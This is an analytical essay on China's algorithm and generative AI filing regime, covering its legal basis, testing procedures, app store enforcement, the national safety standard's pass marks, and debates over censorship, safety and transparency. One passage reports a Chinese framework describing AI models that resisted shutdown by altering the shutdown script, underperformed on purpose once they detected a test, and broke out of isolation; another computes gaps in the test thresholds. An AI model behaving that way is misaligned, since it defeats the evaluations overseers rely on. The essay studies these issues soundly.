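# How Western and Chinese analysts assess China's algorithm filing system

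## What companies must file and how the filings are checked

China's algorithm filing system requires companies to give the state information about the algorithms and AI models they offer to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has run the system since March 2022 and has applied a stricter version to public-facing generative AI services since 2023. Some analysts see the system as infrastructure for censorship, others as a source of transparency about algorithms, and others as a tool of industrial policy.

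Much of the English-language material comes from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, and from the newsletter ChinaTalk. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, writes on AI safety and governance in China, and Angela Huyue Zhang is a law professor who studies Chinese technology regulation. The Chinese term for filing, *beian* (备案), means placing required information on record with an authority, which Chinese law formally distinguishes from obtaining a licence. Chinese legal scholars disagree about what kind of legal act a filing is. 刘 (2025), a graduate student writing in a university journal, argues in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that this dispute has hindered the system.

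### The legal texts

The filing duty first appeared in draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which the CAC released for comment on 27 August 2021. It is Article 20 in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the draft, and its central sentence later became law. Three weeks after the draft, the CAC and eight other bodies, including the Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Public Security, issued guiding opinions on algorithms, a policy document that does not bind companies. Point 9, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the opinions, calls for a filing system with a defined scope and graded categories of algorithm, and for officials to publish the filings and "accept social supervision". The opinions also list among their goals ideological security, openness about how algorithms work, and the competitiveness of Chinese algorithms, so analysts can quote them in support of any of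 the three readings.

The final rules took effect on 1 March 2022. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of those rules, Article 24 covers providers of recommendation services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities". Article 2 defines recommendation broadly, to include personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, dispatch systems such as those for couriers, and algorithms that generate or synthesise content. Providers covered by Article 24 must report their name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text they propose to make public.

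Article 24 requires a company to file within ten working days of starting the service, so on its face it does not demand prior approval. Article 25 supports this reading. If the materials are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to grant the filing, issue a number and publish it, and the only ground for refusal in that article is that something is missing. A company could therefore lawfully run a service for about eight weeks before it had a number. Article 13 requires any provider that carries online news to have a permit, so the drafters could have required a licence here too if they had wanted one.

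Article 27 also requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations", and Article 28 lets the CAC and other departments conduct their own assessments of algorithms and set deadlines for fixing problems. The penalties for not filing are mild. A company first gets a warning and an order to correct the fault. It faces a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) only if it refuses or the case is serious.

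The 2022 rules do not define the phrase about public opinion and mobilisation that triggers the filing requirement. The lawyers McLellan, Leung and Qu, in their overview *Regulating AI in China* (2024), judge the phrase so broad that most providers file to be on the safe side. Pi, Li and Singh compare the Chinese and British systems in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) and conclude that in practice the phrase covers every public-facing AI service, including foreign ones.

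In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video, extended the filing duty and added a second kind of filer. Three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that both the company offering a service to users and the company supplying the technology behind it must file if they meet the public-opinion test. One company can be both. Baidu filed its ERNIE model as a service provider for its consumer app and website, and again as technical support for the products it sells to businesses. Because each entry in the registry (the published lists of completed filings) represents a model in a particular role, the number of entries is not a count of models.

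The Interim Measures, China's rules on generative AI services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers that meet the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. It adds no new procedure, so judging by the texts alone, a chatbot would go through the same online form as a news feed, within ten working days of launch.

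### Two procedures

The CAC kept the original algorithm filing and added a second procedure for generative AI without writing a new rule for it. Practitioners call this second procedure the large-model filing; it is referred to here as the generative AI filing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, is the best early account of it. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, all of whom had taken AI companies through the process. One of them said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

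The algorithm filing is paperwork submitted entirely through a CAC website. China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) reports that the website opened on the day the 2022 rules took effect. A company first files as an entity, submitting its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm, and a signed commitment. Once the authorities accept this, the company describes the algorithm's data sources, model architecture, logic and measures against risk. It also describes the product, including its monthly active users and protections for minors.

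The main document in the filing is the security self-assessment, in which the company sets out the risks of its algorithm and what it does about them. Pi and colleagues found that the CAC has separate templates for seven types of algorithm. A personalised feed, for instance, needs safeguards for content diversity, while a generative service has to cover the security of its model and data. They describe the official review as a procedural check, and the lawyers likewise told Bit Wise that this filing is largely a formality.

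For a public-facing chatbot or image generator it is usually only the start. In the sequence that the lawyers described, the company completes the algorithm filing and the authorities then ask for the generative AI filing as well. The company prepares a longer self-assessment and attaches four further documents:

- its service agreement for the model
- the rules its staff follow when they label training data
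- a list of keywords that the service blocks
- a set of questions for testing the model

The company also creates test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, so that officials can try the model before the public does. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model, usually by further training, and submits it again. This can take several rounds. Once the officials are satisfied, the provincial office publishes the filing, and the national CAC later adds it to a list separate from the algorithm filing website. The regulator and the company seem to stay in contact after launch, much as happens with older online platforms.

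One lawyer said it is not really possible to fail. A company that does not pass changes its model and tries again, perhaps for a long time. The government publishes only the successes, so nobody outside it can calculate a pass rate. The Chinese outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the filing, but that figure is a poor measure of difficulty because research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Zhang and Matt Sheehan, another scholar of Chinese AI policy, have reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether the testing turns the filing into a disguised licence.

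### What the interviews left open

Bit Wise reports that the lawyers contradicted each other on some points. Some said that companies start the generative AI filing themselves, others that it always begins with a request from the CAC. Some said that provincial offices test the models, others that they only pass documents to Beijing. A few had heard that the CAC hires outside agencies to do the testing, but the article doesn't name any. The lawyers also lacked official information on what the testers ask, although they all expected content security to come first. The scope of the filing requirement was also unsettled. McLellan and colleagues read the Interim Measures as excluding services not offered to the public, but ChinaTalk's contributor had heard from people in the industry that officials sometimes wanted filings for products meant only for businesses.

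The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, clarifies part of this. It is undated but probably later than ChinaTalk's account, because it covers a registration procedure that the account does not mention. According to the guide, the company first reports to the provincial CAC office and collects a form. It fills in the form, runs its own assessment and submits the documents and test accounts. The provincial office then reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model falls short, the company revises it according to the office's comments and resubmits. If it passes, the filing goes to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and conducts its own technical review. A company that fails at this stage has to begin the filing again.

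In Guangdong, at least, the province does test, and there are two rounds of scrutiny. Practice may well differ in other provinces. The guide also requires companies to supply two kinds of test account, one with their additional moderation layer switched on and one without it, which the interviews don't mention. Officials can then see what the model produces by itself as well as what users would see, so a company can't rely on a good filter to hide a model's bad outputs.

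In more recent research based on official documents and registry data, Pi and colleagues still describe repeated consultations and testing at local CAC offices, and they find no explicit legal basis for this part of the process. They also doubt whether officials have the capacity to verify everything companies submit. The criteria for the generative AI filing have become firmer, however. A national standard on the safety of generative AI services, available in English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect on 1 November 2025, and Pi and colleagues regard it as the de facto benchmark for the filing.

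### Registration, and how many have filed

In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and wanted to reserve the full procedure for riskier models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. Whether a service qualifies for the lighter procedure that now exists, registration (*dengji*, 登记), depends on whose model it uses rather than on how risky the model is.

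A company whose application simply calls a model that has already completed the generative AI filing, through an API or similar means, registers the application with the local CAC office. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau tells such companies that they can leave out the security assessment report. They still submit the keyword list, the test questions and most of the other documents. It is less certain when a company needs the full filing instead. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a vendor's guide and not an authority on the law, says a company will probably need it if it alters the model's weights, merges models or substantially changes the safety layer.

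The most recent totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. In ten months, filings rose by two-thirds and registrations more than doubled. In September and October alone, the authorities completed 133 filings and registered 224 applications, so most new entries are now applications built on somebody else's model.

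These totals exclude the older algorithm filings, of which Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 by November 2025. A chatbot normally appears on both lists, so adding the two together would count many services twice.

The lists have also begun to include foreign companies' products. In 2024 McLellan and colleagues knew of no foreign-origin company that had filed its global AI products. In July 2026 the CAC published filings for seven generative AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, according to IT之家's *苹果 Apple 智能在列，网信部门发布 7 款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026).

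### App stores as enforcers

A large technology company has more to fear from losing its place in the app stores than from a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, and much of the day-to-day enforcement happens in the stores. 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. They do not name the operator, but AppleMagazine's *Generative AI Apps Purged from China App Store* identifies it as Apple. In its message to developers, the store cited the deep synthesis rules and said that the apps lacked a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The passage that the two lawyers quote does not mention a CAC filing, which suggests that the store, like everyone else that summer, was unsure of the procedure.

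Apple's current rules are far more exact. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Apple added a compliance page to App Store Connect, the site through which developers submit their apps. Every developer with an app on the mainland store must now declare whether it offers AI-generated or synthetic content there. According to Apple's *View China mainland compliance information*, developers who answer yes must enter the filing number and the name on the filing. If the AI belongs to another company, they must also upload an authorisation from the owner, whose name has to match the CAC's published list. Some features, including the distribution of AI-generated content, also require proof of a completed security assessment.

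Apple requires either a large-model number or an algorithm filing number, but does not appear to decide which procedure an app should have gone through. Until it has verified the developer's declaration, it keeps the app off the mainland store but releases it in other countries. Apps already on sale in the mainland store have until 31 January 2027 to comply. Developers can also switch off or geoblock the AI features in mainland China and answer no on the declaration. Article 24 allows companies to file up to ten working days after launch, but an iPhone chatbot needs the number before it can launch on the mainland store.

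## The case that the system is an instrument of censorship

The case for reading the filing system as censorship starts with the CAC, whose core job is to control what people in China read and say online. A company must satisfy the CAC to get the filing number it needs to put a chatbot on the mainland App Store. The rules require services to file because they might sway opinion or mobilise people, not because they might injure or cheat them. Officials also test a generative model's answers, including those on politics, before the public can use it.

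No single analyst makes this whole argument. Two of its main statements predate the generative AI filing, and a third does not discuss filings. The national safety standard for generative AI is a more direct way to check the argument, because it specifies the categories, the numbers of questions and the pass marks.

### From deleting content to ranking it

DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) collected three specialists' comments on the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms the day they were released. One of the three, Rogier Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, pointed out that outsiders already knew about two kinds of content control in China, censorship, which removes information from view, and propaganda, which is content under official control. The draft also covered how platforms present and rank everything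 else. Creemers thought the regulator needed to do this because the internet has produced so much information that selection matters far more than it once did.

The draft's wording supports him. It told providers to promote "positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting and politically welcome content. They were to do this especially on home pages, in lists of hot topics and in pop-up windows, which are the parts of an app that most users see. Creemers also noticed that the draft left out algorithms used by government bodies. Like other recent Chinese laws, it gave people some rights against companies but no strong rights against the state.

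The final rules kept the language about positive energy. Bundtzen (2022) treats them as an attempt to cement control of online discourse. Her paper, *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, was written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism. She argues that China has borrowed the vocabulary of democratic platform regulation, such as user control and outside audits, for a different purpose. She connects the filings to a CAC campaign that ran from April to December 2022, in which companies had to evaluate and correct their algorithms while officials inspected premises and oversaw the algorithms' registration.

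Bundtzen also argues that officials could use keywords, user tags and algorithm logs to follow the public mood. The algorithm filing is weak evidence for this, because companies use it to describe an algorithm rather than to hand over records of what users do. If officials get such records, it is more likely through inspections than through the filing.

Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, extends the argument to generative AI. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, she calls information control a core design requirement of Chinese AI rules. The Interim Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. In practice, she says, developers must keep politically sensitive material out of training data and filter the model's output. She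 cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan or Xi Jinping, evaded them, or repeated the official position.

Those results show that Chinese models are censored, but not how much of the censorship is due to the filing. Wang lists other pressures on developers, including the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law, and a cautious company would probably restrict its model even if nobody tested it. The filing does help explain why, as she reports, some firms deploying a DeepSeek model abroad tried to remove its political slant and failed. If the CAC tested only the finished app, a company could put a filter around an otherwise uncensored model. But officials in Guangdong also test the model with the company's extra moderation switched off, and the national standard applies its main pass mark to raw output. Developers therefore have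 a reason to build the restrictions into the model itself, and those restrictions remain in the model when they release the weights.

### What the national standard tests

The standard's introduction says it supports filing and registration. Its drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security as well as Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In CSET's translation, the standard divides the risks of training data and generated content into 31 types in five groups. It gives some groups more attention than others, setting higher minimum numbers for them.

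| Group of risks | Types of risk | Blocked keywords per type | Test questions per type | Must-refuse questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation | 7 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |
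| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |
| **Minimum for the whole set** | **31** | **10,000** | **2,000** | **500** |

Between three and seven of the 31 types are political, or roughly 10% to 23% of the list, depending on how one counts. Three are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state or the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; and inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability. Four others in the same group could stretch to cover dissent: terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, "false and harmful information", and anything else that laws and regulations prohibit. The eighth, violence and pornography, is ordinary content moderation.

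The first group carries more weight than a simple count suggests. The standard requires twice as many keywords for each type in that group as for each type of discrimination, and it sets no minimum for privacy or intellectual property. The category minimums cover only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, so a company can devote the remaining 7,500 mostly to politics. Companies must also update the list at least once a week, which suits a list meant to follow the news.

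The standard has three main pass marks for a model's answers:

- At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of at least 500 questions that it ought to answer.

The 90% mark is less strict on politics than it sounds. If a company writes the minimum of 2,000 test questions, it needs to include only 50 for each of the three plainly political risks. Those 150 questions are 7.5% of the bank, so a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 75 of them. A model could give forbidden answers to all of these, answer everything else acceptably, and still pass with about 92.5%.

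The model would fail the refusal test. The company needs at least 20 questions for each of the same three risks in that test, or 60 in a bank of 500. A sample of 300 would contain about 36 of them, and a model can pass with at most 15 failures to refuse. A model that answered all 36 would have a refusal rate of 88% and fail. A company can therefore pass with a good deal of unwelcome political content in ordinary answers, but not with a model that will discuss openly subversive requests. These calculations use the minimum requirements, but companies can write more political questions and officials can ask their own.

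The standard limits the crudest form of censorship, in which a chatbot refuses to talk about China at all. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. But a model could refuse every question about China's system and still pass, because with the minimum number of questions, only about 12 in a sample of 300 would concern that subject. The standard also calls for content that conforms to "mainstream perception", which restricts what a model can say when it does answer.

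The rules also cover training data. Companies must sample each source before collecting from it, and they may not use the source if more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. The term covers the first four groups of risks, and a source can be a whole website. If 60 of 1,000 sampled pages on a foreign news site contained such material, the developer could not use the other 940 either. Creemers described a regulator moving from the removal of content to its ranking, and these rules also let it influence what a model learns.

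This standard supports Bundtzen's worry about surveillance more than the rules she was writing about do. It requires services to screen what users type and to announce that they will suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content. If a model runs on the user's device, a security module must check the model's output against keywords and keep logs that the device can upload or export.

CSET cautions in its translation that, given the fierce competition and quick release of models in China, it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the more stringent measures. This doubt fits Angela Huyue Zhang's claim that the rules favour growth. However, CSET's example of the added detail concerns personal information and copyright, not political content.

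### Addiction, prices and delivery workers

Critics of the censorship reading can point to the rest of the 2022 rules and draw much of their material from the same DigiChina forum. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considered much of the draft common sense, such as its requirements that companies protect user data and monitor their systems. She acknowledged the parts about "positive energy" but was more interested in the new duties towards users.

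Toner's example was Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Its algorithm serves one video after another to keep people watching, while Article 8 of the draft prohibited algorithms that addict users. Article 15 would let people see and delete the tags a service had attached to them. Toner doubted that this would change much, because Douyin learns at least as much from what someone watches, and for how long, as from explicit tags. The realistic option was to turn off personalisation altogether, and she thought few people would want to.

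Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, saw the draft as part of a backlash against large platforms. Alibaba, Tencent and others had grown for years with little regulation, and officials now wanted to protect consumers from them. He went into most detail on price discrimination. Platforms had used personal data to estimate how much each customer would pay, and could charge more to people who owned expensive phones or had bought the same thing before. Article 18 banned unreasonable price differences of this kind. Triolo also read the provisions on addiction and minors as a response to fears about harm from online services.

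Creemers did not dispute this, but he wrote that political content was "not the only issue at stake". He noted that Article 17 dealt with the algorithms that dispatch food delivery drivers, whose working conditions had become a topic in the Chinese media. He also described the party as paternalistic about the morality of online services, which would explain rules against both addictive feeds and unwelcome political content. Bundtzen also concedes that the final rules cover addiction, gig workers and the right to switch off recommendations, although she thinks users' choices are still limited to what the party considers acceptable.

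This is a good reply to the claim that the rules as a whole are a censorship law, but it is less convincing about the filing requirement. A shopping site that charges loyal customers more breaks the pricing article whether or not it has to file, because that article applies to recommendation services generally. The filing requirement has a separate trigger, which concerns public opinion. If the drafters had wanted filings mainly to protect shoppers and couriers, they could have tied the requirement to prices or working conditions.

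The difference is smaller in practice, because the broad public-opinion test can also cover shopping and dispatch algorithms. A record of which filings officials sent back, and why, would help, but the CAC doesn't publish one. If it showed that officials often returned delivery companies' filings over the pressure put on drivers, the consumer reading would deserve much more weight.

### Concordia AI's reading

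Concordia AI, which has followed the question since October 2023 in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports, is less concerned with whether the state suppresses speech than with whether Chinese oversight can catch dangerous models. Its review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025), said the generative AI filing "resembles a licensing regime" and tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

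That description is compatible with the censorship reading, but Concordia AI does not treat the system as only a tool of censorship. People worried about catastrophic risks also want governments to have access to models before release. A regulator that already holds test accounts for every public chatbot could, in principle, use them to check answers about nerve agents as easily as answers about Tiananmen.

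The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) makes this harder to judge from official documents, because it means both "safety" and "security". An official who praises AI *anquan* may be thinking of a reliable medical chatbot, a stable society or a model that stays under human control.

In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI arranged Chinese AI policy in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The filing system belongs to the binding layer, but most official attention to severe risks has so far appeared in the less binding layers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the first national standards on AI security, published in final form in 2025, still focused on current harms rather than emerging risks from the most advanced models.

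### Do the tests reach weapons and loss of control?

None of the standard's 31 risks names biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control, though its drafters were aware of such risks. The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. That document, according to Concordia AI, mentioned deceptive models, self-replication and misuse in cyberattacks as "long-term risks", but they are not on the standard's list.

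A determined tester could fit some of them into the standard's existing categories. A recipe for a poison, for example, might count as endangering someone's physical health, which is listed among the risks to other people's rights. But the standard asks for only 20 questions on that risk. Even if a company devoted all 20 to weapons, they would make up about 10 of the 1,000 sampled questions, and a model could fail all of them and still pass the test. The standard also doesn't require any questions on that risk in the must-refuse set, which has a stricter pass mark.

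China's AI regulators now discuss these dangers. Since 2024, TC260 has issued a yearly AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document without the force of law. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern in the second edition about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The third edition appeared on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance, with help from one of the CAC's technical centres.

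TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script, models that performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real external systems. It warns that such behaviour undermines safety evaluations. A bank of 2,000 questions would be of little use for assessing a model that behaves well because it has detected the test.

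The filing has not necessarily changed to match. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC did not hurry to issue new binding law after its generative AI rules, and has kept its influence through the frameworks instead. Testing for severe risks is growing, but mostly outside the filing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a major state-backed testing institution, has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. CAICT comes under the industry ministry, not the CAC. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments, so they appear to be voluntary.

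*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published with the Asia Society in August, supports this view with observations from the July World AI Conference in Shanghai. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that Chinese regulators still focus mainly on information security and on keeping AI away from politically sensitive topics. His contacts close to the regulators said officials use "safety" to mean security and information control. He also found that companies generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the rules. If the filing tests ignore weapons, many developers therefore have little official reason to consider weapons risks.

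Triolo, who had stressed consumer protection in 2021, was more optimistic in the same publication about the direction of Chinese safety work, though his view of the filing was broadly similar. He believed Chinese thinking on safety had changed considerably within a year and singled out the Shanghai AI Laboratory for its ability to evaluate advanced models. But he saw little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulatory approval.

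Both wrote before the third framework came out, and the CAC may have changed its approach since. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, said in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks from combining AI and biology. Flagging these risks doesn't mean that the regulator fails models over them. On the public evidence, the filing tests thoroughly for political and other social content but hardly at all for severe risks.

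Companies publish too few safety results to settle the matter. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. The companies may well have tested others privately, for the CAC or for themselves.

The best evidence would be the questions that officials put to models and the comments they send back to companies. One documented case of a provincial office delaying a politically obedient model because it helped with a pathogen would be stronger evidence than another framework. For loss of control, the questions would not be enough. Officials would have to give a model tools and a task and watch what it did, and it isn't obvious that two chat accounts allow this. A revised national standard would be nearly as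 informative if it had a category for these risks and a separate pass mark that good answers on other subjects could not offset. In November 2026, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an aggregator's summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, said that China was preparing safety standards aimed partly at AI that might escape human control, but gave no date for them.

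## The case that the system provides transparency

People who call the filing system transparent can mean that officials learn how companies' algorithms work, that the public does, or that the published lists show the shape of China's AI industry. Officials learn a good deal, at least about generative models, but the public learns almost nothing about how any one algorithm works. The lists give a rough picture of the industry, though the totals are easy to overinterpret.

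### What officials learn

Chinese legal writers often defend filing as a way for the state to gather information. In *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of administrative filings of all kinds, Wang Youhai (2023) argues that filings exist to give regulators information and not to prohibit an activity. According to a Chinese commentary on the 2022 rules, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, the algorithm filing also serves to publish information and encourage companies to govern themselves.

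In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) puts more weight on holding platforms to account. Zhang, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the essay for the state-run China Daily. She groups filing with security assessments, risk monitoring and enforcement, which together set legal boundaries for platforms. She says worries about opaque decision-making, among other concerns, led to the rules.

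She doesn't explain how filing itself would hold anyone to account, but the mechanism is fairly easy to infer. A company files a description of its algorithm and safeguards and names a person responsible for it. If the algorithm later behaves differently, officials can compare it with the filing and contact that person. Pi and colleagues note that the 2021 guiding opinions instruct officials to punish violations they discover through filings. A published case in which officials caught a company this way would be good evidence for the argument, but neither Pi and colleagues nor Zhang Linghan gives one.

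Liu Tianlong (刘), the graduate student who wrote about the dispute over the filing's legal nature, thinks filing also helps rule-making. Liu describes a repeating cycle in which companies report the problems they have while filing and officials correct the rules that overlooked those problems.

The system's transparency depends on what companies write in the form, and two accounts from December 2022 seem to conflict. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, found a page in the system's user manual that asked companies to name every training data set and its source. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, an article in a leading Chinese law journal, registered an account and found that the form marked the fields for the model and its training data as optional. A company could leave them blank without affecting its filing.

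Both accounts can be right, since a manual can show a field that companies are not required to fill in. An's finding is also consistent with the law, because Article 24 requires a self-assessment report but does not mention training data. Officials would therefore always have received a company's own assessment of its risks, but not necessarily the facts they needed to check it. The form may have changed since, and Pi and colleagues list data sources and model architecture among the core information that companies must now provide.

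For generative models, officials rely less on what the company reports because they can question the model themselves through test accounts. This lets them check whether the safeguards described in the self-assessment work, though not what data the developer used.

Officials also have to understand and use the information they receive. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), an article in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, finds that agencies do not adequately perform their filing duties. Wang Youhai describes a similar problem across Chinese administration, where some filings lead to no real supervision.

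Regulators seem to want more information than the filings give them. Li (2026), in *China pushes e-commerce platforms to share algorithm data with regulators*, reported in July that China was moving to make online retailers share key data on how their algorithms affect products' visibility and sales. A filing describes an algorithm but does not show how it treats a particular seller from day to day. The demand for this data is only weak evidence against the filings, though, because the agencies that want the data may not be the ones that hold the filings.

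### What the public learns about one algorithm

The CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022, and Sheehan and Du found almost no meaningful detail in them. Weibo, a social media platform, said it compiles its list of trending searches by adding search, discussion and sharing popularity, then multiplying the sum by an interaction rate, a formula an outsider could more or less have guessed.

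Little seems to have improved. According to Pi and colleagues, the published information consists of:

- the algorithm's name and category
- the company and the product
- the algorithm's main purpose
- the filing number

The authorities receive the self-assessment, data sources, model architecture and test results but do not publish them. The CAC releases the lists in batches as Word files, and Pi and colleagues found no web interface for searching or filtering them. Anyone who wants to count the dispatch algorithms on file has to download the lists and compile the data by hand.

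Liu, by contrast, says the official filing website has a public query function that gives an algorithm's category, the responsible company and some account of its basic principles. The most likely explanation for the difference is that people can look up a filing they already know about but cannot search the whole collection. Article 26 of the 2022 rules supports this explanation, because it requires a company to display its filing number in its app with a link to the published information. The link could help a user check a single app, but it would not let a journalist compare fifty of them.

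The link's usefulness depends on the text it leads to, and companies have wide discretion over that text. Article 16 requires them to publish the basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanism of a recommendation service "in an appropriate way", but Liu complains that the rules don't specify which details from the filing the public should see. Wan Wenting and Peng Feirong (2024), in *Research on Implementing Algorithm Transparency through Standardization*, also find that companies decide how much detail to give. According to An, the 2021 guiding opinions and the draft rules treated transparency as an obligation, while Article 12 of the final rules merely encourages companies to make their ranking and recommendation rules clearer. An takes the change as a sign that the drafters had doubts about making transparency compulsory.

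### The comparison with Britain

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese system with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. They read 26 documents, including laws, official guidance and blank filing forms, and analysed the public entries in both registers. They compared the registers' aims, legal basis and scope, the information each requires, and the rules for publishing and updating entries.

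| | China's algorithm filing | Britain's register |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Companies with public-facing services | Central government and some other public bodies |
| Entries | 5,822 in November 2025 | About 80 by 2025 |
| Official review | Yes, with testing for many generative services | None |
| What the public can read | A few descriptive fields | Data, model design, performance, human review, risks |
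| Finding an entry | Word files released in batches | Searchable website with filters and email alerts |
| Updating an entry | Within ten working days of a change | After any change the organisation considers substantive |

British readers get far more information, but nobody verifies it. Pi and colleagues give the example of a tool that two police forces planned to use to assess the risk of further domestic abuse. Its entry, published in 2022, describes the data behind the tool and lists 46 risk factors. It also says there will be an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the police had not added one, and the entry did not mention that they had put the tool on hold, which Pi and colleagues learned from other sources.

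China's deadline for updates looks stricter, and a company there has more to lose by ignoring it. But outsiders cannot see most of what a company files, so they cannot tell whether it keeps the filing current.

The two registers also cover different things. A police force has no competitors who might copy its risk model, so Britain can ask it for more openness than it could easily demand of a company. A European register of private-sector AI systems would make a fairer comparison, but Pi and colleagues note that none currently exists. The Chinese lists leave out algorithms the government uses. Wan and Peng want China to extend filing to these algorithms, partly so that the public will accept them more readily.

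Pi and colleagues note that they studied how officials designed the registers and did not assess whether either one is effective. They also could not observe how Chinese regulators verify technical submissions or what procedures those regulators follow. Their comparison is therefore strong evidence about what the public can see but much weaker evidence about what officials know.

### What the lists reveal about the industry

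The most original part of Pi and colleagues' argument is that a list of poor entries can still be informative if it is long enough. They found that the 5,822 entries came from 3,787 organisations. Generative services for users made up 67.3% of the entries, and generative technology supplied to other businesses made up another 20%. That leaves only about 740 entries for the feeds, rankings, search tools, content filters and dispatch systems that were the original subject of the rules.

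The number of filings has also grown quickly. Liu reports 940 filings for synthetic content by April 2024, and Pi and colleagues' percentages imply about 5,080 generative filings 19 months later. Some of this increase is growth in the industry, but some must reflect better enforcement, as app stores began to ask for filing numbers. Treating every new filing as a new product would therefore overstate how fast Chinese AI was growing.

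Company size is harder to infer. Pi and colleagues found that 76% of the organisations had a single entry and concluded that most participants are small, but the number of entries doesn't establish size. A large bank with one chatbot would have one entry, as would a start-up with three employees. The most frequent filers were Tencent with 33 entries, ByteDance with 23, Baidu with 19, SenseTime with 16 and Xiaobing, a chatbot company that began inside Microsoft, with 14. Together these five hold less than 2% of the total, which shows that a great many organisations file, but not how users or revenue are divided among them.

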